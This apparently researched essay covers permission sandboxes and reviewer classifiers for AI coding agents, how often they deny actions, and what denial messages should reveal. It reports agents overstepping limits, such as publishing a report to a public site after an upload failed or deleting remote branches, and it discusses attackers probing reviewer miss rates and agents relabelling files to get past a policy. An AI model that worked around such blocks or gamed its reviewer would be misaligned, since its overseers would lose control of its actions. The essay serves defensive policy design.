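One of the impossible tasks requires a count computed from a dataset on a blocked site. In 13 trials the agent submitted the right number anyway, perhaps because the model had memorized it.

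### Denials in deployed products

Denials are much rarer in companies' published figures about their own products. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions it reviewed and approved the rest. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. They also report approval rates of 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox and 99.93% for all actions. Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

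The available figure for Claude Code comes from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog. A team at Gusto, a company that sells software to small businesses, found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The article doesn't give the number of sessions or the number of denials in each.

| Setting | What is counted | Share with a denial |
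|---|---|---|
| Boundary-Bench, strictest policy | Trials | 33% |
| Claude Code at Gusto | Sessions | about 10% |
| Codex at OpenAI | Actions sent to the reviewer | 1% |
| Codex at OpenAI | All actions | 0.07% |

The figures differ partly because some count denials per action and others per session. If every action had an independent 0.07% chance of denial, a session of about 150 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. The Gusto and OpenAI figures could therefore reflect similar rates, although the products differ and real denials tend to cluster.

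The benchmark and OpenAI's snapshot also count different events. The benchmark's total includes every failed connection and forbidden write, even those caused by a package installer. The snapshot's seven denials are decisions by the reviewer, so a command that the sandbox blocks and the reviewer then approves counts as an approval.

The policies differ even more. Boundary-Bench applies one fixed policy to tasks that other people wrote for an unrestricted machine. The reference solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks need the network. They use 30 domains, but the allowlist covers only nine, and the researchers deliberately did not add the other 21. A company that deploys an agent can add the hosts the agent needs for its work, and a reviewer can approve a reasonable request that no rule covers.

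A deployed agent also has fewer chances to accumulate denials. It can ask the user for help, which the benchmark's agents could not do. OpenAI says Codex may continue after a denial only with a "materially safer alternative", and both products interrupt an agent after repeated denials.

People refuse requests slightly more often than OpenAI's reviewer does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people reject 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. The low rate for single prompts may therefore partly reflect the inattention described earlier.

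The same article describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier denied that request and referred the decision to the user. The workaround was more dangerous than the original upload, although the agent was only trying to finish its task.

Rare denials can still be informative. Suppose an agent expects each reviewed request to have a 1% chance of denial. Counting only whether each request was approved or denied, the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot would provide about 47 bits of information in total, and the 713 approvals about 10. But no single session would receive all of these answers, and each decision depended partly on its own conversation, so the total is a poor measure of how well any one agent could predict the reviewer.

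### Persistence and learning

An agent persists if it keeps trying after a denial, and it learns if earlier answers help it predict later ones. A log of denials measures persistence directly, but it can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate learning. An agent may learn only one fact from eighty-six failed attempts to reach one host, while an agent that predicts the policy perfectly can avoid every forbidden request and leave no denials in the log.

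Coding agents tend to persist after errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after an error had made success impossible. The figure covers many kinds of error, so it doesn't show how agents respond to denials in particular.

The record of a failed call can also lead a model to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small language models were to write a certain tool call before and after seeing it fail. When the models had four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Having the call's text in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect, whatever the reported result. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing its text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The experiment shows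 how repetition can arise without any belief that the next attempt will work. However, the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents, so the results don't show how often this happens in current products.

Larger models also repeat denied requests. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, with up to 27 billion parameters, as customer-service agents while a separate program blocked forbidden actions. When denials gave no reason, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, so 37% of the calls were repeats. They later completed 5.5% of the denied actions by meeting the missing requirement. When denials gave reasons, repeats fell to 27% of blocked calls, and the agents later completed 9.1% of the denied actions. These results measure whether an agent can correct a particular request, which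 it might do without being able to predict whether a different request would be denied.

#### Remembering a disclosed rule

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use information from earlier rejections. Ten models planned household tasks under about 41 hidden constraints per task, such as having no iron in the house. When a plan broke a constraint, a simulated user told the model which one, so the model didn't have to infer the constraint and only had to respect it from then on.

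Even so, the models broke already disclosed constraints about 0.8 times per task on average. About 18% of tasks ended early because a model produced two plans in a row that were still invalid but broke no new constraint. GPT-5, the most accurate model, broke disclosed constraints about 0.4 times per task and completed 68% of tasks. Newer models may do better, but a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

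Agents can also overlook useful information they find themselves. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted solutions in the environments of Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents came across them in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, another benchmark, agents read that a certain command returns the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7% of attempts. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so the gap doesn't measure inattention alone. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent will use every hint in a denial message.

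#### Predicting new cases

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of learning. Agents chose among four actions in simulated business decisions, and a hidden rule determined which action was best in each case. The rule could take one of four forms: requiring all of several conditions, requiring any one of them, adding up weighted factors, or applying factors in order of priority. The agents knew the possible forms but not which one applied or which factors mattered. Before each batch of cases, they could test as many cases of their own design as they liked.

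The table gives the number of different test cases per episode and the score on new cases for five of the eight models. Random choices score zero on average and perfect choices score 100%.

| Model | Test cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 35% |

The weaker models ran fewer tests, so Wang and colleagues required a minimum number to see whether more testing would help. The average rose from 33.9 to 53.8 tests per episode, but scores fell by two points. When the researchers instead let the agents keep earlier cases and their results in view, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. The agents could learn from informative examples but often failed to choose them.

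Their descriptions of the rule also tended to be incomplete. Gemini named only 67% of the factors that mattered, though about 95% of those it named did matter. An agent that learned a sandbox's rules in the same way might correctly identify several restrictions and still miss others.

These scores don't directly show how well an agent would learn an authorization policy. Each test showed how well all four actions would have done, which is much more informative than a permission or denial. The agents also knew they were supposed to discover a rule, while a coding agent usually has another task to finish. None of these studies measured how accurately an agent can use earlier denials to predict what a sandbox will allow or deny.

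Wang and colleagues also changed the rule partway through each episode without telling the agents, much as an administrator might edit an allowlist during a long session. The six models that had learned something by then scored an average of 26.9 points lower in the next batch, and none fully recovered. In 36% of the episodes in which the researchers could compare the answers, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change.

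## Deciding whether the policy needs to be secret

Before estimating how quickly an agent could learn a policy, an administrator should ask what the agent could do if its instructions contained the complete policy. If the administrator is content for the agent to make any request the policy permits, it hardly matters how quickly the agent learns the rules. If the policy permits something dangerous and the administrator is relying on the agent not to find it, the number of requests needed to learn the policy is only an estimate of how long the agent will take to find it.

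When knowing the policy would help an agent do harm, it is usually better to change the policy than to keep it secret. If an allowlist still includes a file-sharing site that one project needed last year, deleting the entry solves the problem whether an agent would have found the site on its first request or its 999th.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

This idea comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates one of them as "the method must not need to be kept secret". An army can then lose its cipher manual to the enemy without harm, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later shortened the requirement to "The enemy knows the system."

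Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "open design". Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, for a computer security course. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it before they rely on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and that certainly applies to a sandbox that runs on thousands of laptops.

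A password is a policy that permits only one combination, which is the kind of policy that takes the most requests to learn. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a million guesses per second, trying half of them would take about 5 × 10²⁴ years. If the key leaks, the administrator can replace it in minutes. Internal host names make poor keys because people can guess them, logs can leak them, and changing them is a lot of work.

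A policy meets Kerckhoffs's requirement if publishing it would do no harm, even if the administrator keeps it private. Saltzer and Schroeder give practical reasons to go further and publish it, and the use of agents adds another.

### Telling the agent the rules

An agent that knows the rules doesn't have to discover them by failing. The agents in Boundary-Bench knew nothing about the benchmark's allowlist, although Davidovich and colleagues had adapted it from a list that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code on the web. An agent on the statistics task described earlier could have gone straight to the permitted repository if its instructions had included the allowlist.

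The company behind the code editor Cursor tried giving its agents this kind of information, as *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) describes. The team first added the sandbox's limits and instructions for requesting more access to the description of the tool that runs shell commands. Agents still repeated blocked commands without requesting more access. The team then changed the failure messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to recommend asking for permission. Agents recovered much better after that, and scores on the company's internal benchmark improved significantly, though the article doesn't give the figures.

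Stating the rules in advance was therefore not enough by itself, which fits the earlier finding that models often break constraints they have been told about. Describing the rules takes the administrator little effort, though, so when a rule isn't sensitive, there is no reason not to provide both an advance description and a useful error message.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have public general rules. OpenAI keeps the default policy for Codex's reviewer in a public code repository, and a company that uses Codex can replace the section that describes its own circumstances. Claude Code prints its classifier's built-in rules on request, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode. Anthropic has also released the source code of its sandbox to make the boundary auditable, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. Organizations that use either product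 decide who sees the details they add.

An administrator who puts a rule in an agent's instructions should assume that other people can learn it. Anyone who reads the agent's output may see the rule, and hostile text in a file or web page may cause the agent to repeat it.

### Reasons to keep a rule secret

In a footnote on open design, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge that some people disagree with the principle, especially those used to military security. These critics generally accept that protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance, but they would still keep the design secret because attackers then have to work harder and run a greater risk of detection. An agent runs that risk only if somebody reads the log of denials. If nobody does, secrecy only slows the agent down.

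#### Rules that reveal what exists

A rule can reveal a secret by naming it. If a policy denies access to a folder called "merger-with-Acme", anyone who reads the policy learns about the merger without opening the folder. The same is true of a file named after an employee under investigation.

An organization's settings for Claude Code's classifier can reveal much more. Anthropic suggests listing the organization's code repositories, storage buckets, internal domains, key services, sensitive data locations and production systems. The entries are written in ordinary prose, as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer. They help the classifier distinguish internal destinations from outside ones, but an intruder who read them would also know where to look.

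The administrator can often avoid the problem by rewriting the rule. A policy that permits only the project folder protects the merger folder without mentioning it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend granting access explicitly for another reason. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate, so people notice it quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden items tends to permit something harmful and may go unnoticed.

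#### Rules that detect misconduct

Fraud and abuse rules are often triggered by signs of misconduct rather than by the harm itself. If a service suspends any account that sends more than 500 messages an hour, a spammer who knows the limit will send 499.

A numeric cutoff won't stay secret for long if a spammer sees the result of each attempt at once, since binary search can find it among a million values in 20 requests. Secrecy works better if suspensions come days later, or if the spammer loses an account with each wrong guess.

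A sandbox might have an alarm on a decoy, such as a fake password file that no legitimate task would open. The alarm won't catch an agent that knows which file is fake. The real passwords still need their own protection, because an agent might never touch the decoy.

#### Reviewer models

An administrator who finds an error in a fixed rule can correct it permanently, but a reviewer model's errors are spread across too many possible conversations for anyone to list them all.

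Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's classifier show how hard the errors are to eliminate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

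Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary work. But it shows why knowledge matters, since someone who picked attacks from those sets at random would succeed about once in 14 tries, while someone who knew which ones worked could use only those.

OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which hostile text tried to hijack the agent, and 90.3% of those in which the agent overstepped on its own. They don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They released the reviewer as open source anyway, expecting community scrutiny to help improve oversight. But an attacker may be able to practice on a private copy, where no denial limit applies.

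The written policy describes what the reviewer should block, which is much less useful to an attacker than a list of harmful actions the reviewer wrongly allows. So it makes sense to publish the policy and the overall error rates but keep specific errors private until they are fixed. Some test cases should stay private even from the reviewer's developer. Apollo's second set, for example, was a fair test only because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to it.

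### Checking the policy directly

An administrator can read a policy's rules, so they can check whether it is safe by having a program analyze every possible request without making any. They can't tell by waiting for problems because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, ordinary users rarely try improper routes.

The program translates the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits. To compare an old policy with a new one, it searches for a request that only the new policy permits and then for one that only the old policy permits. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, describe the four possible results:

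| Does only the new policy permit some request? | Does only the old policy permit some request? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The policies are equivalent |
| Yes | No | The new policy is more permissive |
| No | Yes | The new policy is less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | The policies are incomparable |

This gives the administrator the equivalence query that an agent lacks, and a counterexample if the policies differ. An agent needs 1,034 requests to confirm the ten-pair rule from earlier, even if it knows the rule is monotone. An administrator who has the rule's text needs none.

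#### A musician's storage policy

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a musician who wants to make a few songs public from an Amazon storage bucket. The original policy has one statement that lets anyone read any file and another that denies everyone every file. Denials take priority on Amazon's system, so the policy permits nothing. The musician then changes the second statement to deny every file except those matching two patterns:

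- names that begin with "mp3s/A1/" and end with ".mp3"
- names that begin with "lyrics/A1/" and end with ".txt"

The new policy is correct, but this is hard to see because it permits files through an exception to a denial. The researchers' tool, PolicySummarizer, first derived an exact description of the permitted files, which was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortened it to the two patterns, and the tool then confirmed that the short version matched the exact one. If the musician had forgotten the ".mp3" ending, the summary would have shown that the policy also permitted files such as "mp3s/A1/contract.pdf".

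Vatsa and colleagues also compared 546 policies with versions altered by a program. The altered version was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The analysis ran out of time on only 26 pairs, so the method can usually determine how two policies compare. Because the changes were automatic, these figures don't measure how often real edits loosen a policy. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%.

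Asking a language model to read the policy is less reliable. The reasoning models in the same study correctly predicted 59% to 68% of individual access decisions, on tests where guessing would get 50%. Grok 3 did best, and current models may do much better. Even so, an administrator who needs certainty should use the formal analysis and let the model explain the result.

#### Counting what a policy permits

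A program can also count the requests a policy permits to measure how permissive it is. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) does this for policies written for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon uses a similar count in Zelkova, its service for analyzing customers' policies. One of Zelkova's criteria for classifying a policy as public is that the policy permits access from more than a set number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*).

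Counting the addresses in a range can expose a typing error. Administrators often write a range as a starting address followed by a slash and the number of binary digits, out of 32, that must match it. A range ending in "/24" leaves eight digits free, so it contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses. If the administrator accidentally types "/2" instead, the range contains 2³⁰ addresses, or about 1.1 billion.

A low count doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because a single permitted request can do serious damage. Counting hosts can be especially misleading, because the agent can use any function it can reach through a permitted domain. Anthropic therefore recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability. An administrator should ask what the agent could do at each permitted host, including whether it could upload data there.

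These methods work on formal rules, not prose instructions. A reviewer model that interprets prose instructions has to be tested on examples, which gives an error rate instead of a proof. Formal analysis can also miss a fault in the software that enforces the rules. Davidovich and colleagues guarded against this by testing each sandbox before the agent started. They checked that it blocked forbidden operations, resisted attempted bypasses and allowed permitted operations. They discarded any sandbox that failed a required check.

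### Sorting the rules

An administrator can take each rule through the following steps:

1. **Assume that the agent knows the rule.** If the rule permits a request that would be unacceptable, fix the rule before deciding whether to keep it secret.
2. **Check whether the rule reveals something that should stay unknown.** If it does, try to replace it with a general rule that doesn't mention the resource. If a denial would still give the resource away, hide its existence by making the denial look the same as the answer for something that doesn't exist.
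3. **Check whether someone who knew the exact condition could do the same harm without triggering the rule.** If so, withhold the condition and the reason for each denial. Set a date to review the rule, because others may eventually work it out.
4. **Publish every other rule,** both in the documentation and in the agent's instructions.

Most rules in an ordinary coding sandbox will reach the last step, because they concern public package registries and standard system folders. The table applies the procedure to some hypothetical rules:

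| Rule | Decision | What the agent may know |
|---|---|---|
| Permit downloads from listed package registries | Publish | The full list |
| Deny writing outside the project folder | Publish | The whole rule |
| Block transfers that match a fraud pattern | Withhold the reason | That the company screens transfers, but not the pattern |
| Deny access to files about an unannounced merger | Hide the resource's existence | Only that unlisted folders are off limits |

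## Choosing what a denial says

An administrator who wants to keep a rule secret must leave it out of denial messages, because an agent will soon learn the rule if the messages explain it. For rules that aren't secret, these explanations are often the agent's best guide to what to do next.

Denial messages matter more for agents than for most earlier software. According to *AuthZEN Access Request* (2026), a draft standard for requesting permissions, administrators have traditionally fixed a program's permissions during setup, so denials at runtime were uncommon and usually pointed to a configuration mistake. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it can run into denials even when it is set up correctly.

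Suppose an agent tries to save a file in a shared folder and the policy forbids it. The reply could reveal anything from nothing at all to the exact permission the agent lacks:

| What the denial reveals | What the agent might read |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that the folder exists | "Not found" |
| Only the refusal | "Forbidden" |
| The category of rule | "Blocked by a file-permission rule" |
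| The failed condition | "Your access covers reading files but not writing them" |
| The change that would gain access | "Request the files:write permission from the project owner" |

### Hiding what exists

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the current version of the HTTP standard, defines separate codes for a missing resource (404) and a forbidden one (403). A server may send 404 instead of 403 if its owner doesn't want to reveal that the resource exists, according to MDN's *403 Forbidden*. Some products offer this as a setting. JFrog's platform for storing software packages normally returns 403 to a logged-in user who lacks permission, but an administrator can switch that to 404, according to JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources*.

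Returning a 404 for a hidden item only works if the agent can't tell it apart from the 404 for an item that doesn't exist. The wording and the server's response time have to match, and folder listings and search results have to leave out the hidden item.

Hiding things also confuses people who have a legitimate reason to ask about them. *Access control design* (2024) describes a workplace whose new file system hid every folder that a user couldn't open. People kept mentioning files that their colleagues couldn't see. Some asked for access, were told they had it, and found out much later that some folders were still missing.

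If a sandbox returns a 404 for a configuration file that the agent isn't allowed to read, the agent may believe the file doesn't exist and write a new one, or tell the user that the original has disappeared. It may also suspect a typing error and try other spellings, which adds useless requests. It therefore makes sense to use 404 only for resources whose existence is secret.

### Bare refusals and encoded reasons

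A bare 403 is useful in one way, because according to MDN, a program that receives it should expect the same request to fail again. Software doesn't always act on this, as the many repeated network requests in Boundary-Bench showed.

When some operations in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, refuse a request, they return the reason in an encoded message. Only someone with a separate permission can decode it. The message is encoded because the details may include privileged information that the requester shouldn't see, according to AWS's *decode-authorization-message*.

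The decoded message shows who made the request, what action they tried to take and on which resource. It also shows whether a rule explicitly denied the request or no rule allowed it. In AWS's example, a user with the role "Developer" tries to start a virtual machine. The decoded text identifies the statement that denied the request and lists details such as the machine type and region.

An agent can pass such a message to its user without learning why it was denied. But the agent often runs with its user's credentials, and if those include permission to decode the message, the agent can read it too. An administrator who relies on the encoding to hide the reason should give the agent a separate role without that permission.

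When AWS refuses to start a virtual machine, it may now state in plain text, alongside the encoded part of the refusal, that no policy attached to the user allows the action. An agent can then learn that the problem is a missing permission, which an administrator might be willing to add.

### Naming the rule

AWS has made its other denial messages more informative in stages. Since 2021 they have included the type of policy responsible, such as a "service control policy", which applies across an organization. In early 2026, AWS began adding the identifier of the exact policy. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reports that AWS's storage service, S3, started doing the same on August 13.

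According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, the message includes the policy's identifier only when the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy, and it never includes the policy's text. A developer can send the identifier to an administrator, who can then open the right policy without searching through all of them.

An agent can still learn something by comparing identifiers. If a failed upload and a failed deletion return the same identifier, a single policy blocked both. A descriptive identifier would reveal more, so a sensitive policy should have a meaningless one.

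Codex and Claude Code explain denials in ordinary language. Claude Code's classifier has more than twenty built-in rules for blocking actions, including rules against destroying data, weakening security and skipping reviews. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction from Anthropic to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. Trębacz and colleagues intend Codex's rationale to give the agent enough information to continue safely without asking the user.

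Such reasons often concern what the user has authorized, and disclosing those carries little risk. One agent in Anthropic's incident log was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. An agent that learns the reason can ask the user whether to include remote branches. It can't supply the authorization itself, because the classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose.

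### Stating what would gain access

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. The program holds a token that covers certain permissions, called scopes, such as reading files. If it tries something the token doesn't cover, the server can return a 403 with the error "insufficient_scope". The server may also list the scopes the request needs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, recommends that option. In the July 28, 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises servers to list every scope the operation needs in a single reply. If an operation needs three scopes, the program gets one refusal before it succeeds when the server lists them all, and three when the server reveals them one at a time.

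The program can then ask for a new token that covers its earlier scopes and the missing ones. A separate authorization server decides whether to issue it and asks the user if necessary. The program therefore doesn't gain a scope by knowing its name, so the reply can be completely explicit as long as somebody checks the new request properly.

An MCP server may publish a list of the scopes it supports, but its denials may name scopes that aren't on the list. An administrator who wants to keep a permission's existence secret has to check both the list and the denials.

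The list of scopes also has to reach someone who can use it. MCP servers send it in a reply header, which the agent's harness reads but may not pass on to the model. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a Cursor user reported that the editor didn't show the server's requests for extra permission, so the user had to log out completely and start the consent process again.

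A denial can also be useful without explaining the rule. In the OpenID Foundation's *ARAP* (2026), another draft standard, a denial can lead to a request for approval, which the system tracks under an opaque identifier. Approval doesn't by itself permit the action, and the system normally decides again afterward. In principle, an agent could get access this way without learning why the policy had blocked it.

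### What an uninformative denial cannot hide

If denials give no reason, an agent still learns whether each request succeeded, so each attempt remains a membership query. Binary search and the method for learning conjunctions need only yes-or-no answers, so they take as many requests without reasons as with them.

To hide that it had blocked a request, the sandbox would have to report that the request succeeded. This could work only where the agent can't check the result. It would also mislead the agent, which might then tell its user that it had saved a file or sent a report when it hadn't.

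Leaving out reasons does take away shortcuts. Suppose a policy requires some of 20 attributes, and the agent knows that a request with all 20 succeeds. Three attributes are in fact required, but the agent doesn't know how many there are. The number of requests it needs to learn the rule depends on what each denial contains:

| Content of each denial | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| No reason | 20 |
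| Every category with a missing attribute (four categories of five attributes) | 5 |
| One missing attribute | 4 |
| Every missing attribute | 1 |

If denials give no reasons, the agent has to remove each attribute in turn. If they list the categories, it can remove one attribute from each category at once, because the reply shows which removals mattered. If each denial names one missing attribute, the agent can start with none and add each one the sandbox names, which takes three denials and a success. If denials list every missing attribute, an empty request reveals the whole rule.

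In this example, removing the reasons from denials means the agent needs up to 20 times as many requests to learn the rule, but 20 requests is still very few, so uninformative denials only cause a short delay when the rule is this simple. For an allowlist of unrelated hosts, withholding a message that would only say "this host is not on the list" adds no protection, because the agent can work that out from the refusal.

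### Explaining a denial without revealing the policy

A system can choose explanations that help the requester without revealing anything confidential. In *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004) presented one such system, called KNOW. They focused on permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, where a person who is refused may not know why. They describe KNOW as the first work to provide useful feedback of this kind while protecting the policy.

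KNOW combines three things:

1. **A decision diagram.** The system represents the policy as a kind of flowchart that asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and ends at "permit" or "deny". If two parts of the flowchart would be identical, the diagram contains only one copy.
2. **Costs.** A cost function expresses how hard it would be to change each condition, so the system can prefer practical advice.
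3. **A meta-policy.** This second policy determines which parts of the first one the feedback may reveal.

The system then looks for a way to reach "permit" that is cheap and that the meta-policy allows it to describe.

For example, a made-up policy permits a release if the tests have passed and either the release window is open or a manager has approved. An agent requests a release while the tests are failing, the window is closed and no manager has approved. Fixing the tests takes 10 units, waiting for the window takes 30 and getting approval takes 50.

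The easiest way to gain access is to fix the tests and wait, which has a difficulty score of 40. But the dates of the window might reveal an unannounced product launch. If the meta-policy hides the window condition, the system recommends fixing the tests and asking the manager, for a total score of 60. If the meta-policy also hides the approval rule, the system has no complete explanation to give. It could still mention the tests, but then the agent might fix them and get another denial.

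#### EXTree

*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) aims to make such explanations fast enough for large policies. According to the paper, KNOW and a later system, CUE, produce feedback by analyzing the whole policy, which becomes slow as policies grow. EXTree arranges the policy as a tree in which each level tests one attribute, such as the requester's role, and each branch represents a value of that attribute. A request follows the matching branches until none fits. The program then searches outward from that point for a branch that leads to permission, with limits on how far it looks and how many attributes it may change.

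The order of the attributes in the tree mattered a great deal. Chowdary and Sural put the attributes that are hardest to change near the top, so that the easier ones lie close to where requests usually fail. On a computer-generated policy with 1,000 rules, this order produced an explanation for 95% of denied requests, in about a millisecond each. A tree that put the attributes with the highest entropy first produced none within the same search limits.

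They then hid a growing share of the conditions in that policy and measured how often the program could still find an explanation:

| Conditions the program may reveal | Denials with an explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

The administrator of a policy like this one could hide a fifth of the conditions and still explain every denial, although the recommended changes became somewhat harder to make. Even with nothing hidden, the explanations required between three and four changes on average. Chowdary and Sural didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

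One weakness of selective explanations is that when an agent usually gets an explanation, it can infer from a missing one that a hidden condition was involved. To prevent this, the administrator has to withhold explanations for a whole group of denials, including some that would be safe to explain.

The other weakness is that the lowest-cost change may defeat the purpose of the rule. In one of Chowdary and Sural's examples, the program advises a manager in human resources to move to the finance department, at a cost of 50. When the policy hides that option, the program recommends lowering the manager's security clearance, at a cost of 70. A person would probably dismiss either suggestion, but an agent might follow similar advice if it could. Suppose a policy permits uploads only of files labeled "public", and the agent can edit the labels. The easiest way to gain access is then to relabel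 the file. Before a system gives this kind of advice, the administrator should make sure the agent can't change the relevant attributes without someone's approval.

### What poor messages cost

When a denial gives no reason, people tend to guess at a fix. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) used data from online forums and mailing lists to study how administrators dealt with legitimate users who couldn't get access. Many administrators tried one change after another until the problem went away, often granting too much access, and 38.1% of the problems ended with an insecure change. The researchers consider inadequate feedback a fundamental reason.

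People who post on forums probably have harder problems than most, and a study like this can't prove that the messages caused the mistakes. Shen, Shan and Zhou tested that directly in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. They recruited 32 professionals who had managed servers and gave each six real problems to fix, three on a file server and three on a database. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the original log messages. The other half saw messages with added details, such as the missing privilege or the setting responsible, and nothing else differed between the groups.

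| | Original messages | Detailed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 96 | 96 |
| Insecure fixes | 27 | 1 |
| Not finished within 30 minutes | nearly a fifth | none |

When insecure fixes were excluded, participants with detailed messages were also 2.8 times as fast. In one database problem, the user lacked a rarely used privilege called REFERENCES, but the original message was only "permission denied". Eight of the 16 participants who saw it gave up guessing and granted the user every privilege on the table, while nobody who saw the detailed message did.

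The same can happen with agents. If an agent keeps failing for no visible reason, its user may remove the restriction altogether, and the administrator then loses several rules because of a message meant to protect one. Users already loosen permissions to avoid interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write.

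#### Whether reasons help the agent

There is less evidence on how reasons affect the agent itself. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, but its system always gives a reason, so the figure doesn't show how often Codex would recover from a bare refusal. A capable agent might often find another route anyway, especially if the blocked action was one of several ways to do the task.

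The LEANGUARD experiment did compare denials with and without reasons. Models later completed more of the denied actions when they were given reasons, but the increase was less than four percentage points. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because LEANGUARD counted only cases in which the agent met the missing requirement, while OpenAI's result also includes cases in which Codex found a different solution.

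A test of the reason's own effect would have to separate it from the advice that comes with it. Codex and Claude Code both combine the reason with an instruction about what to do next, and the instruction alone might account for much of the recovery. Researchers could save a session at the moment of a denial and continue it four times, with a different message each time:

| | No instruction | Instruction to find a safer path |
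|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | Bare refusal | Instruction only |
| **Reason** | Reason only | Both |

Everything before the denial would be identical, so any consistent difference in what followed would come from the message. The researchers should count both successful recoveries and attempts to get around the block, because the reason given in a denial could help an agent find an unsafe route as well as a safe one. OpenAI already monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer.

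Such an experiment needs many denials. If agents recover 55% of the time when a denial gives a reason and 45% when it doesn't, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 390 denials in each of two independent groups. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, seven denials per 10,000 actions, collecting 780 would take about 1.1 million actions. Researchers could collect them much faster by running agents under a stricter policy.

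### Keeping the full reason in the operator's log

The administrators in Shen and colleagues' experiment benefited from details in a log that the person denied access never had to see. An operator can therefore give the agent a short message and log the full reason. This avoids most of the disadvantages of keeping a rule confidential, because whoever has to fix a mistaken denial can see exactly what caused it.

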